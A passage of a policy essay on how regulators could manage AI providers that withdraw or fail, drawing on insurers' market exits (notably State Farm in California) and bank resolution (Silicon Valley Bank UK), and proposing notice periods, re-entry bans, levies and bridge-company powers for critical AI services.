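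A regulator should take users' distress seriously when deciding how quickly a product must change and what help users receive. Dropping the rule because of that distress would reward the company for making people dependent. De Freitas and colleagues suggest requiring companies to explain in advance how they will prevent harm when users form strong attachments. A company that had to plan for a product's end before launch would find it harder to claim later that the product could not be ended safely.

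Attachment to a companion chatbot also isn't necessarily harmful. In the research that Do and colleagues review, some studies found that companions reduced loneliness, while others linked heavy use to more loneliness and dependence. Grief at losing a chatbot doesn't show that it was harmful, since people also grieve for pets that were good for them. The case for a rule has to rest on evidence about how the product affects people while they are using it.

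### Ways to soften the ending

In Do and colleagues' data, changes made without adequate warning did not produce a reliably larger immediate reaction, but expressions of depression grew faster afterwards. They also cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an AI interaction ended, especially those who were strongly attached. But warning alone is not enough. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead and offered no other help, and its users organised digital funerals.

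Advance notice leaves users fully exposed to the product until the last day, whereas a taper reduces their exposure gradually. As a hypothetical example, suppose a sudden stop harms a user as much as 60 more days of normal use, and either 28 days' notice or a 28-day taper would halve that harm. Either one would then avoid harm equal to 30 days of use. But the notice period adds 28 days of normal use, for a net benefit of 2 days, while a steady taper adds only about 14 days' worth, for a net benefit of 16.

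If the product is twice as dangerous, a sudden stop is only as bad as 30 days of use, and halving the shock prevents only as much harm as 15 days of use would cause. Notice then does more harm than good, and the taper barely prevents as much harm as it causes. A regulator should therefore allow less time when the daily danger is high, as it may be for a chatbot that encourages suicidal teenagers. It can allow several months when the risk is mild and the users are adults.

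Exporting their chat history lets users keep a record or try to rebuild the companion elsewhere. Inflection, an AI company, offered this to users of its chatbot Pi when it turned to business customers. Do and colleagues group export with other practical help, such as refunds, farewell conversations and temporary access to an old model. Where companies offered none of these, the immediate rise in expressions of loneliness was larger, with odds about 49% higher. The difference then shrank by almost 4% a day, which would close it in about ten days. The study does not show which kind of help was responsible for the difference.

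A rebuilt companion may not feel like the same one. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) cites an experiment in which artificial agents moved between bodies, and a shared memory was not enough to convince people that they were dealing with the same agent. Exported conversations can also prolong grief. One person in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study kept feeding old conversations into new chatbots, but each copy failed. The person wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". A regulator should still require export, because people have good reasons to want their own words, but it should not expect the files to replace what they lost.

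A company can provide crisis support by showing helpline numbers, training support staff and telling users in advance where to get help. These measures cost little and do not extend anyone's use of a dangerous product. Do and colleagues found no reliable link between practical help in general and suicidal expression, but they did not test crisis support separately. Crisis support should be a minimum condition of any planned ending, so that the task does not fall to volunteers, as it did on Replika's forums.

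In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, when a companion turned cold, the option to return to the original lowered mourning from 51 points to 39, still far above the 8 points for a companion that never changed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a danger in hoping for a return. Users who believed they could reverse a change tended to keep trying to fix it, while those who thought it final more often reflected and moved on. However, the paper's summary of common patterns also lists repeated attempts at a fix among people who believed the loss was permanent.

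The case for keeping an old model is strongest when a company is just replacing it with a newer product. If the old model is itself dangerous, a regulator could let existing adult users keep it until a fixed date, with extra safeguards and no new users. Luka applied one of these limits when it restored erotic role-play. It excluded people who had joined after the start of February, but it set no end date. Releasing GPT-4o's weights, as campaigners want, would remove all the limits. Adults could keep the model as long as they had a computer to run it, but OpenAI could no longer keep children away from it or fix faults in copies that other people were running.

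## How US states and federal law handle insurers that leave

Luka, OpenAI and Character.AI each chose how much warning to give users. An American insurer has less freedom when leaving a market, because it needs a state licence and many states also control its prices. Insurers often object to those prices, and some have threatened to leave. Regulators have therefore spent decades dealing with companies that could stay but would rather leave, as an AI provider might.

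### Six months' notice and a five-year ban

The federal regulation *Guaranteed renewability of coverage*, published by eCFR, normally requires American health insurers to renew a policy if the customer wants it, but it lets them leave a market altogether. In the individual market, where people buy their own insurance instead of getting it through an employer, the statute published by govinfo requires a departing insurer to notify the state and every customer at least 180 days before their cover ends. The insurer must also end all its individual policies in the state, so it can't drop only its sick customers. It may not sell individual policies there again until five years after the last one ends.

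An insurer that drops only one kind of plan must give 90 days' notice and offer those customers its other plans. The regulation as published by govinfo (2014) also applies the 180-day rule to insurers leaving the market for employers' plans. Delaware's law on large employers' plans, available from Counsel Stack, requires the insurer to tell regulators at least three working days before it tells customers.

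Without the five-year ban, a profitable insurer would have good reason to leave for a year and come back if it was confident that its absence would make officials drop an unwelcome rule. Suppose an insurer earns $20 million a year in a state, a new rule would cost it $8 million a year, and leaving would cost it $5 million once. If it stays and complies, it earns $60 million over five years. If it leaves and the state drops the rule within a year, it loses $5 million in the first year and then earns $80 million over the next four, for a total of $75 million.

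With the ban, the same insurer would spend $5 million to leave and earn nothing in the state for five years. That would leave it $65 million worse off than if it had complied, so its threat is no longer credible. But if the rule cost $30 million a year, staying would lose the insurer $50 million over five years, and it would leave despite the ban. The ban therefore discourages bluffing but doesn't keep an insurer from leaving if the rule makes it unprofitable to stay. It also prevents the state from winning an insurer back with a late concession, the way Australia won back Facebook after eight days.

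The ban applies only to an insurer that leaves the whole market, so an insurer can avoid it by leaving only part. In 2016 Aetna warned the Justice Department that it would pull back from the public exchanges, the official marketplaces for individual health insurance, if the department sued to stop it from buying its rival Humana. The department sued, and Aetna cut its exchange business from 15 states to four. It kept selling individual policies outside the exchanges in most of the same places, so it remained in the market as the statute defines it. A federal judge still blocked the merger in January 2017 and found that Aetna had left some counties to improve its position in the lawsuit.

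### What states add, and who pays

States regulate most other insurance, and many control how an insurer leaves. California's insurance code requires a departing insurer to settle what it owes residents and to find another licensed insurer to take over its policies, except those it has a right to cancel. The departing insurer pays for this, usually by giving the new insurer enough money to cover expected claims.

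A home insurer can also shrink gradually by declining to renew policies, which typically last a year. Some states limit this. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, Florida temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in large numbers, then let each insurer drop no more than 5% of its home policies a year to reduce its hurricane risk.

California bars insurers from cancelling or refusing to renew home policies because of wildfire risk for one year after the governor declares a state of emergency over a wildfire. The ban covers ZIP codes within or next to the burned area. Ricardo Lara wrote the law as a state senator in 2018 and first used it as insurance commissioner the following year. The California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire insurance crisis leads commissioner to call for first-ever statewide non-renewal moratorium* (2019) estimated that his order helped at least 800,000 homes.

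The moratorium protects people whose homes did not burn, since their insurers might otherwise stop covering the whole area. Owners whose homes were destroyed have up to 24 months of protection. A 2025 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 675.55*, extended the one-year rule to commercial property. In each case the insurer carries the risk and the state pays nothing, though the insurer can ask to raise its rates. It can still refuse to renew for reasons other than wildfire, and it does not have to accept new customers.

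Homeowners whom no ordinary insurer will accept can turn to an insurer of last resort. In California this is the FAIR Plan, a pool that private insurers must jointly support. People can get coverage from it immediately, but its policies cover less than ordinary ones. In a normal year, customers' premiums pay for the plan's claims. Premiums were not enough after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, and Lara approved a $1 billion charge on insurers in proportion to their market share. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, had to pay more than $165 million. Insurers could recover up to half of the charge from their own policyholders, so people who had never used the FAIR Plan helped pay its claims.

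Raising money this way gives insurers a reason to leave before the next disaster. If State Farm had left before the charge, each remaining insurer would have paid about a fifth more.

If an insurer becomes insolvent, the state's guaranty fund pays its customers' claims up to a legal cap. The money usually comes from the surviving insurers, which often recover it from their customers or through lower taxes. Guaranty funds don't help people whose solvent insurer has decided not to renew their policies.

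### State Farm in California

State Farm General, the State Farm group's home insurer in California, asked in February 2023 to raise homeowners' premiums by 28.1%, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Settlement Stipulation*. Three months later it stopped selling new home policies but kept its existing customers. It cited construction costs, exposure to disasters and the price of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves (WGLT's *State Farm to stop selling new homeowners policies in California* (2023)).

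*State Farm's California freeze*, an article reposted by United Policyholders, asked whether the freeze was a bargaining move, since the company was still renewing policies in places prone to fire. The state approved a 20% rate increase that December. But in March 2024, State Farm announced that it would not renew 72,000 policies, on 30,000 houses and 42,000 apartments (Fortune, 2024). This suggests that it really did want less business in California.

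In June 2024 State Farm asked for another rate increase, of 30% for homeowners. The Los Angeles fires came seven months later, and in February 2025 the company asked for part of the increase immediately. When Lara did not grant this request, State Farm said that it "must seriously consider its options" in California.

State Farm General's finances were good reason to take the warning seriously. The company said it had paid out $1.26 for every dollar of premium over nine years. Its surplus, the money left to absorb losses, had fallen by more than $1.2 billion in two years and stood at about $620 million after the fires, according to Insurance Business' *California approves emergency rate hike of up to 38% for State Farm*. But these figures cover only one company in a large group. State Farm General expected the fires to cost it $7.6 billion before reinsurance and only $212 million afterward,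 because its parent was its main reinsurer. Some of the subsidiary's costs are income for the parent, so the subsidiary's accounts alone aren't enough to determine whether the group would gain by leaving.

In March, Lara offered State Farm a deal, asking it to pause all pending non-renewals and cancellations for the rest of the year and to get $500 million from its parent (California Department of Insurance, *CDI Follow up Meeting re State Farm General Insurance Company*, transcript, 2025). He accepted less in the order he signed in May, under which the parent lent $400 million and State Farm promised not to begin any new large-scale programme of non-renewals in 2025 (California Department of Insurance, *Commissioner Lara adopts judge's ruling on State Farm emergency rates*, 2025). In return, State Farm could charge homeowners 17% more from June while a full review continued. No insurer had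 won an increase this way before, according to LAist's *State Farm wins first-ever emergency rate hike in California*.

The review ended in a settlement, which Lara approved on 23 July 2026. The table compares what State Farm asked for with what it received.

| Type of policy | Increase sought in June 2024 | Emergency increase, 2025 | Final increase, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 30% | 17% | 17% |
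| Renters | 52% | 15% | 15.65% |
| Condominium owners | 36% | 15% | 5.8% |
| Rental dwellings | 38% | 38% | 32.8% |

State Farm had to refund condominium owners and landlords what they had overpaid, with 10% interest, and must return for another price review by 2027. Consumer Watchdog's *State Farm Settlement Saving California Consumers Approximately $530 Million Receives Final Approval* measures the saving in its title mostly against State Farm's original request. A company that expects to bargain may ask for more than it needs, and Consumer Watchdog, as a party to the case, has reason to make the saving look large.

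The two public accounts of State Farm's promise differ. The California Department of Insurance describes a moratorium on non-renewals and cancellations for at least another year (*Department of Insurance, Consumer Watchdog and State Farm reach settlement agreement*, 2026). Consumer Watchdog describes a promise not to start new block non-renewals of homeowners' policies during 2026, and to keep certain policies the company had planned to drop in fire areas. Consumer Watchdog's version would still let State Farm drop customers one by one. Neither account mentions any promise to sell new policies.

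Lara was responding to more than a threat. The judge who heard the emergency request found that State Farm was in "extraordinary financial distress", and an insurer's promise to stay is worth little if it cannot pay claims. The higher prices and the loan from its parent company made State Farm less likely either to become insolvent or to leave.

Kristin Rosi, the department's former chief administrative law judge, sued Lara in September 2026. She alleges that officials approved rate increases through procedures with no basis in law and retaliated when she refused to change her rulings (Sumagaysay (2026), in *Fired judge's lawsuit alleges California was illegally approving insurance rate hikes*). The department declined to comment, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

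California's dependence on State Farm made it harder for the California Department of Insurance to punish the company. Examiners checked 220 State Farm claims from the Los Angeles fires and found 398 violations in 114 of them, including late investigations and low payments. The department's *California takes legal action against State Farm after investigation finds widespread mishandling* (2026) added 34 violations from consumer complaints. If every violation drew the $10,000 maximum for a wilful violation, the fines would total about $4.3 million, a trivial sum for a company that has paid more than $6 billion in claims from the same fires.

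S&P Global reported that the department also asked for power to suspend State Farm's licence for up to a year. State Farm (2026) replied that this could "cripple" the state's home insurance market, since it insures more than a million homes there. The fines are probably too small to change the company's behaviour, and a suspension might hurt homeowners more than it helped them. In May the hearing still had no date, according to the North Platte Post (2026).

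State Farm still wasn't selling new home policies at the end of August 2026. In September it filed plans to start again, but only for owners who had made their homes more resistant to wildfire (Law360's *State Farm Plans Calif. Return For Fire-Hardened Homes*).

### How far the Constitution lets a state go

An insurer that a state forces to stay can argue that the state is taking its property without compensation. The usual starting point for this argument is *Brooks-Scanlon v. Railroad Commission*, a 1920 US Supreme Court case. A Louisiana lumber company also ran a small railway at a loss, and the state ordered it to keep the trains running. Louisiana's highest court thought this fair because the lumber business could cover the loss. The US Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Holmes wrote that the state could not make the company spend its sawmill profits, or any other money, on the railway.

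The Court left states some room to make a company keep running one business if it wants to keep another. In *Broad River Power v. South Carolina* (1930), it let the state require a power company to keep running its loss-making streetcars in Columbia. South Carolina's courts had treated the company's rights to sell electricity and run streetcars as a single grant, so the company couldn't abandon the streetcars and keep the profitable electricity business.

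New Jersey applied a similar idea to car insurance, which its drivers must buy. In the 1970s Nationwide tried to leave that market by declining to renew its policies, and the insurance commissioner, James Sheeran, went to court. In *Sheeran v. Nationwide* (1979), the state's supreme court sided with him because it considered insurance so important to the public that the state could regulate how a company left the business.

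A 1990 New Jersey law went further by requiring a car insurer to get the commissioner's approval for its withdrawal plan. The commissioner could also make the insurer surrender its licences for other kinds of insurance, along with its sister companies' licences. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld these rules in 1992, in a case involving Twin City Fire, part of the Hartford group.

The 1990 law also made insurers help pay off more than $3 billion of debt left by a state-created pool for drivers who could not get ordinary insurance. State Farm sued, and in 1991 the court upheld the law but interpreted it as still entitling insurers to a fair return. New Jersey could therefore slow an insurer's departure and make it costly, as long as the insurer could charge enough in the meantime to earn that return. None of these cases establishes how long a state may make a company wait.

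Tying an insurance group's licences together can make it much more expensive for the group to leave one line of insurance. State Farm has almost 7.8 million policies in California, and only 2.8 million belong to State Farm General, its home insurer. If leaving home insurance also meant giving up the other five million policies, many of them for cars, the group would lose far more business.

### Whether limits on exit keep newcomers out

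An insurer deciding whether to enter a market also has to consider how it could leave. Suppose it has an even chance of earning or losing $10 million a year for three years, and will know which after the first year. If it can leave then, entering is worth $10 million on average, because it would either earn $30 million or lose $10 million. If it must stay for all three years, it would either earn or lose $30 million, so entering is worth nothing on average.

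The evidence from real markets is weaker than the logic. GEICO left New Jersey's car insurance market in the 1970s and returned in 2004, a year after the state loosened its insurance rules. Several other insurers arrived around the same time. But New Jersey had also controlled prices tightly and made insurers accept almost every driver, and the 2003 reforms dealt largely with those rules. The insurers may have entered mainly because they expected to make more money.

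In California, it is similarly hard to tell whether compulsory renewal discourages insurers from selling new policies. An insurer that sells a policy in a fire-prone area may later have to renew it for a year, which is a reason not to sell it. Most of the state's 12 largest home insurers have paused or limited new sales since 2022, but State Farm blames low prices and slow approvals.

Since January 2025, California has tried to encourage sales by letting insurers base prices on computer models of future disasters and on their reinsurance costs if they commit to covering more homes in risky areas. *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reports Consumer Watchdog's estimate that insurers had requested or secured $571 million in price increases and promised 12,189 new policies, or one for about every $47,000. Only five of the ten companies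 had promised any new policies, partly because some said they already covered enough risky homes.

The increases also pay for risks that insurers already carry, so $47,000 is not the price of a new policy. The department called the count incomplete and premature but had not published its own. It has cited slower growth in the FAIR Plan as evidence of recovery. A regulator that grants a concession in return for a promise should at least require the company to report, by a fixed date, whether it has kept the promise.

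### Applying these rules to an AI provider

A notice rule for AI could copy health insurance's distinction between dropping a product and leaving the market. A provider retiring one model might give 90 days' notice and offer another, while a provider leaving the country would give 180. Even 180 days may be too short for many users, given how many software projects in Kim's study moved late. A hospital would also have to test its new model, which a homeowner changing insurers doesn't have to do.

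Enforcement would be harder against AI providers than against insurers. Insurers want to keep their licences, and a state can often reach money they have set aside for claims. Most AI providers need no licence, and a foreign one may have few local assets. A government could ask large providers for a deposit and keep it if they leave without notice. The notice rule would need an exception for shutdowns ordered by another government, such as the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026, because the provider cannot choose the timing.

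A re-entry ban would work best against a provider that earns a lot in the country and hopes to return once officials relent. It would do little against one that earns almost nothing there. A five-year ban would also deprive local users of several generations of the provider's models. A ban of one or two years might deter most bluffs with less harm to users. It would have to cover sales through other companies, or the provider could return immediately through a cloud platform. The legislature should set the length in law, since officials who can waive the ban will come under pressure to do so as soon as users complain.

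A fallback for AI could be funded much as the FAIR Plan is. Large AI providers could pay a levy in proportion to their local revenue, and the money would keep a tested model running on reserved computers for hospitals and other dependent users. In the earlier invented example, such a fallback was worth $22.5 million a year. If providers earned $2 billion a year in the country, a levy of about 1.1% would raise that amount. The government should collect the money in advance because a few companies dominate AI, and the departure of one could remove a large share of the levy's revenue just when the fallback was needed. Providers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, as insurers do.

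A moratorium on cutting off existing users is the hardest tool to apply to AI. When California makes an insurer renew a policy, it wants the same coverage to continue. A regulator enforcing an AI safety rule may think the product is dangerous, in which case a duty to keep supplying it would undermine the rule. The duty could instead apply to an older model that the regulator considers safe enough, for a limited time and at a price that covers the provider's costs. Those terms would also help the duty survive a constitutional challenge.

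Insurance is easier to hand over than an AI service because a policy fixes what the insurer will pay and in what circumstances. A second insurer with enough money can take on the same obligations without the customer noticing. An AI contract describes the service only loosely. A hospital relies on how one model behaves with the hospital's records and instructions, and a rival can't take that over by signing a document.

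An insurance policy also runs for a set term. When State Farm declines to renew, the customer remains insured until the policy expires, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in an evening. Users who depend on an AI service could get similar protection by buying it for a fixed term that the provider has no right to end early.

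## How regulators keep a failing bank's services running

An insurer that leaves a state usually has months to do so, but a bank can fail in a day, and its customers still have wages to pay the next morning. Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, recalled in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that during the 2008 financial crisis the British government could either let a bank collapse or bail it out with public money. Parliament later introduced a third option, called resolution, in which an authority takes control of the failing bank and keeps its essential services running, while shareholders and creditors bear the losses.

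### From the plan to the handover

The Bank of England, Britain's resolution authority, chooses in advance a preferred strategy for handling each bank's failure. *Planning to fail* (Smith, 2026) describes the current policy. A bank with more than £40 billion in assets should expect a "bail-in", which turns some of its debt into shares so that its lenders become its owners. It must have enough suitable debt in place beforehand. A bank with less than £25 billion will probably go into a special insolvency procedure that pays insured depositors first. For banks in between, the Bank of England chooses between a bail-in and a sale. In the United States, large financial groups write their own plans, known as living wills, for going through ordinary bankruptcy without endangering the financial system.

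The Bank of England can use its powers to take over and stabilise a bank only if four conditions hold, according to its *Statement on Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank must be failing or likely to fail, and it must not be reasonably likely that anything else will prevent the failure. Intervention must also be necessary in the public interest and achieve something that winding up the bank would not.

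The authority can then transfer the bank to a buyer without the consent of its shareholders, customers or counterparties (the other parties to its contracts). If the authority finds no buyer, it can use a bridge bank, a temporary company that it owns and runs until it can sell the business.

The handover could still fail if counterparties all cancelled at once, as many financial contracts allow when one side gets into trouble. British law stops them from treating the resolution itself as a default, provided the bank keeps meeting its main obligations. It also lets the Bank of England suspend termination rights until midnight at the end of the next business day. American law suspends these rights for a similarly short time in derivatives and some other financial contracts. These suspensions give the authority time to move contracts to a new owner while blocking cancellation only briefly.

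A bank also needs its computers and payment systems. After a sale, companies in its former group must keep providing the services it needs, for reasonable payment. British supervisors require banks to agree in advance that their contracts with outside suppliers will continue through a resolution. These duties are of little use if the supplier has collapsed or is outside the jurisdiction of British courts.

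Shareholders lose their money first, followed by creditors in the order that insolvency law sets. If a creditor loses more than it would have in an insolvency, the Treasury pays compensation and later recovers the cost from the industry.

### The sale of Silicon Valley Bank UK

Silicon Valley Bank, based in California, served technology and life-science companies and their investors. Its British business began as a branch, legally part of the American bank. British supervisors required it to become a separate company in July 2022 because they expected its insured deposits to pass a threshold. The new company had to hold its own capital and cash, so the Bank of England later had a viable business to sell.

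On Friday 10 March 2023, as Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, customers of its British subsidiary withdrew £2.9 billion, about 30% of the subsidiary's deposits. Its cash fell from £2.6 billion to £335 million that day, according to a letter to Parliament from the governor of the Bank of England (Bailey, 2023). The subsidiary met every withdrawal, and its assets still exceeded its debts by £1.4 billion. But the Bank of England doubted that it could survive more days like that, and the subsidiary relied on its parent's technology even to make payments.

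The Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024) describes the weekend before SVB UK was sold to HSBC. The preferred strategy was insolvency, and at 11 pm on Friday the Bank of England announced that it would go ahead unless meaningful new information emerged. Potential buyers also learned from the announcement that SVB UK was for sale. Several looked at its records, but by Sunday evening HSBC was the only credible bidder. Officials kept preparing for insolvency until about 4 am on Monday, when they could be sure of the sale.

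By 7 am HSBC had bought the bank for £1. The American parent lost its shares and another £355 million of capital it had put into the subsidiary. Customers kept their accounts, and the same staff and systems served them, so they spent no time switching.

Insolvency would have been much worse for customers. Only £306 million, or 4.6% of deposits, was insured. (A Treasury minister put the share at 14% in Hansard's *Draft Silicon Valley Bank UK Limited Compensation Scheme Order 2024 Debate* (2025), but Bailey's figure of 4.6% comes with a breakdown.) Customers would have received up to £85,000 each within seven days, then waited for liquidators to sell the bank's assets. A start-up with £2 million in the bank and a monthly payroll of £200,000 would have received less than half a month's wages in the first week.

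Bailey thought there was a reasonable chance that depositors would eventually get all their money back. An independent valuation later found that general creditors would have done worse in an insolvency than officials had estimated that weekend. Even if everyone had been repaid in full, some companies might have run out of money while they waited.

As the last credible bidder, HSBC could insist on a condition for buying the bank, which was that the government exempt its new subsidiary from ring-fencing, the British rule that separates everyday banking from riskier business. The government agreed to a permanent exemption, with limits to stop HSBC from moving other business into the subsidiary. Sam Woods, the head of banking supervision, told MPs that this was a good decision but that regulators should resist if other banks asked for the same treatment in normal times. Although resolution had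 removed the failing bank's bargaining power, the buyer had gained some. A company asked to take over a critical AI service in a weekend could similarly seek an exemption from a safety rule.

### Zhang's case against the American plans

The American parent was about twenty times larger than its British subsidiary. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and takes over failed banks, moved the parent's deposits to a bridge bank. By Sunday evening the authorities had promised to protect every depositor, although more than 90% of the deposits were uninsured. The Federal Reserve also offered emergency loans to other banks. First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, later bought much of the business. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) puts the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $20 billion.

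Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, considers this a failure of the system that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act requires the largest groups to prepare living wills. If ordinary bankruptcy would be too dangerous, the FDIC can use its "orderly liquidation authority" to take over the parent company and move its subsidiaries to a bridge company, where they keep operating. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Treasury secretary must all agree to the takeover. Some firms spent as much as a million working hours a year on their living wills, but in March 2023 regulators used neither these plans nor the liquidation authority.

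Zhang argues that these tools are unsuited to a system-wide panic because they deal with one firm at a time. Rescuing one bank doesn't reassure other banks' customers the way deposit insurance or emergency lending to all banks can. He also thinks regulators are too frightened to use the tools even when only one firm is in trouble. In the first hours they can't tell how far the trouble will spread, and influential customers are demanding a rescue, so they choose a method they have used before.

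SVB is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. With about $200 billion in assets, it was below the $250 billion threshold for a Dodd-Frank living will, and it filed its 2022 plan under an FDIC requirement for banks above $100 billion. The orderly liquidation authority does not cover insured banks, because the FDIC could already take them over. The FDIC did use a bridge bank and sell much of the business, but it abandoned the principle that large depositors should bear losses.

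Credit Suisse, which ran into trouble the same month, is a better example. The Swiss supervisor had approved the bank's emergency plans a year earlier, and the Financial Stability Board later found that the authorities could have carried out a resolution. Instead, they arranged a takeover by UBS, with $108 billion in central bank support and a $10 billion government guarantee against losses. They also wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds, denied its shareholders a vote and waived competition law. Zhang recommends that Congress lower the American threshold to between $10 billion and $50 billion, so that regulators can practise on firms whose failure would do less harm.

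Smith, who runs resolution at the Bank of England, argues that preparation is valuable because it gives officials several options. Officials could prepare for both an insolvency and a sale of SVB UK because they had rehearsed with other authorities. For Credit Suisse, the Bank of England was ready to give a Swiss resolution legal force in Britain. Smith accepts that a severe case might need temporary public money and that insolvency can cut customers off from their accounts for too long. To reduce that disruption, a 2025 law lets the Bank of England use money from the industry to recapitalise a small bank and keep it open.

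SVB UK shows that an authority can keep a small bank running, but officials dropped their preferred strategy within three days, and only because a buyer appeared. The Bank of England's *What happened to Silicon Valley Bank UK?* counts two earlier uses of its resolution powers, in 2009 and 2011. Neither involved a large bank, so Britain has not yet tested its plans on the kind of failure that worries Zhang most. The preparation for SVB UK was still useful, because the separate company, its capital and the legal power to transfer it overnight made the sale possible. An AI regulator should likewise check that a provider's service could be transferred, not just that the provider has written a plan.

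### What an authority would need to run an AI service

If a large AI provider ran out of money on a Friday, an authority would need control of six things to keep its service running on Monday.

| What it needs | What happens without it | How to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody can run the model | Keep a current, secure copy within the authority's reach and ban its deletion |
| Serving software | The model cannot handle customers' requests, accounts and settings | Store the code, access keys and instructions, and rehearse a restart |
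| Safety systems | The model may run without its filters or monitoring for misuse | Treat these systems as part of the service, and keep the power to switch off dangerous features |
| Staff | Faults go unrepaired | Identify essential employees and set aside money to retain them |
| Cloud contracts | The cloud company may cut off an insolvent customer | Require it to continue in return for payment |
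| Cash | Computing bills and wages go unpaid | Require a reserve or create an industry fund |

Staff may be the hardest resource to secure. An authority can seize a company's computers, but it can't force the engineers to stay, and rivals could hire many of them within days.

The stay on cloud contracts would also have to last much longer than the stay for a failing bank. The authority can transfer a bank's contracts over a weekend, but moving a large AI service to another cloud might take months. A cloud company shouldn't have to give a failed customer free computing for that long, so the authority would need money to pay for it from the first day. The British government, for example, funded the liquidation of the cloud supplier UKCloud.

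Selling the AI provider whole would spare users from testing a new model, but the most likely buyers would be its competitors, so users would depend on fewer suppliers. If investors had lost confidence in the whole industry, there might be no buyer, and Zhang's objection to rescuing one firm at a time would apply. A bridge company could keep the existing models running for some months. It would not have to pay to train new ones, which dependent users could do without for a while.

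*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a paper from the American advocacy group New Consensus, proposes a law along these lines. A council of regulators would designate AI and computing companies that hospitals, banks or public agencies could not easily replace. These companies would have to keep technical documentation, put their code in escrow and plan for their own conversion into public bodies. If one failed, a new federal agency would run it as a bridge company and could forbid anyone from deleting its data or model weights. A tax on high-end AI chips and large training runs, and premiums from the designated companies, would pay for this.

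The proposal goes far beyond keeping services running, because it would permanently turn a failed AI developer into a non-profit research institute. The government would then have the same conflict of interest over safety rules as with any national AI company. The price formula would also cause disputes, because it counts physical assets and intellectual property that has already earned revenue, but not future earnings. Creditors could argue that an ordinary sale would have paid them more, the complaint that Britain's compensation rule for creditors is meant to settle.

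### A solvent provider that chooses to leave

SVB UK counted as failing even though its assets exceeded its debts, because it was unlikely to be able to keep paying its customers. An AI company that could not pay its cloud bills might meet a similar test, but a profitable one that withdrew to avoid a safety rule would not. The takeover power in New Consensus' proposal also depends on failure, so it would not cover the profitable company either.

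A legislature could create a separate power for this situation. To be fair and usable, the law would need to:

- designate critical services in advance, based on how many dependent users could not switch within the required notice period;
- let the authority act when a provider stops serving those users early, or announces that it will;
- require the authority to show that a less drastic measure would not protect them;
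- limit the authority to running an existing version of the service for a fixed period;
- compensate the owner and give it a quick hearing in court;
- exempt shutdowns that another government has ordered.

Compensating an AI provider's owners would cost much more than compensating a failed bank's. HSBC paid £1 for SVB UK because valuers found that its shares would have been worth nothing in an insolvency, and the British government later confirmed that the former owner was due no compensation. A solvent AI provider's business is valuable, and constitutions and human rights law protect its owners' property. If the provider made $100 million a year in profit in the country, buying the local business might cost $1 billion. Running it for six months would deprive the owner of about $50 million in profit, which customers' fees could cover. A temporary power is much cheaper and easier to defend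 in court than a permanent takeover.

The authority could use this power only on assets within its jurisdiction. When OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023, there was no working copy of ChatGPT in the country for the government to take over. One remedy would be a rule like the one that turned SVB's British branch into a separate company. Once a foreign AI provider had enough dependent users, it would have to serve them through a local company that had its own copy of the model weights and serving software, and its own computing contracts and cash.

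A local sales office could not keep an AI provider's service running if the parent company withdrew it. Even SVB UK, a fully licensed bank, needed its parent's systems, and the Bank of England had to work with the FDIC to keep them available. A local copy of the model's weights would give thieves another target, and the provider's home government might refuse to allow its export. Some providers would stay out of the country to avoid a requirement to keep a copy there.

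If the version in use were dangerous, the authority would have to run a safer older version or a modified one it had already tested.

### Moral hazard and the argument over a backstop

If a company or its lenders expect a rescue, they have less reason to avoid risk. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose an AI company borrows $10 billion for data centres, and each year there is a 10% chance that it will fail and its lenders will lose half their money. The lenders will lose an average of $500 million a year, so they will charge at least that much in extra interest. If they believe the government will repay them, they won't charge the extra interest, and the company can take the same risk far more cheaply.

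This worry arose in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's computing. After criticism, she said OpenAI was not seeking one. Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. Sacks, the White House adviser who distinguished needing AI from needing OpenAI, ruled out a federal bailout.

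In March 2023, as Zhang recounts, Sacks had publicly urged the government to promise that all of SVB's depositors would be safe and to place the bank with a larger one before Monday. The two positions are compatible, because a government can protect a company's customers without protecting its owners. But investors know that an official who has promised not to intervene will face similar appeals when a critical AI service is about to stop. A resolution law would make the refusal to rescue investors more believable, because the government could keep the service running without rescuing them.

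A similar regime for AI companies would have to impose losses on lenders as well as shareholders. New Consensus would wipe out the shareholders and recover executives' bonuses, but would have the government take on the failed company's senior debt (the debt repaid first). If that meant repaying those lenders in full, they would have little reason to charge a risky company higher interest, even if an industry levy covered the cost. Britain's bail-in rules avoid this by requiring large banks to issue debt whose holders know they may lose their money.

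Protecting customers also creates moral hazard. Woods told MPs that many of SVB UK's customers had kept their money in that one bank, though Bailey noted that start-ups find it hard to open several accounts. A hospital that expects the government to keep its AI supplier running may likewise stop paying for a fallback. In *Silicon Valley Bank UK*, a letter about the sale, Treasury minister Griffith (2023) argues that letting banks fail is generally important for market discipline. To limit this risk with AI, the authority could guarantee continuity only to dependent users and only for a few months, and require larger institutions to show that they had tested a fallback.

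## The liquidation of UKCloud and the use of escrow

Britain's special insolvency procedures for banks, water companies and railways put continuity of service first, but it had no such procedure for a company that hosts government computing. When UKCloud became insolvent in October 2022, the Cabinet Office instead paid a liquidator to keep its machines running while customers left.

### Leaving UKCloud

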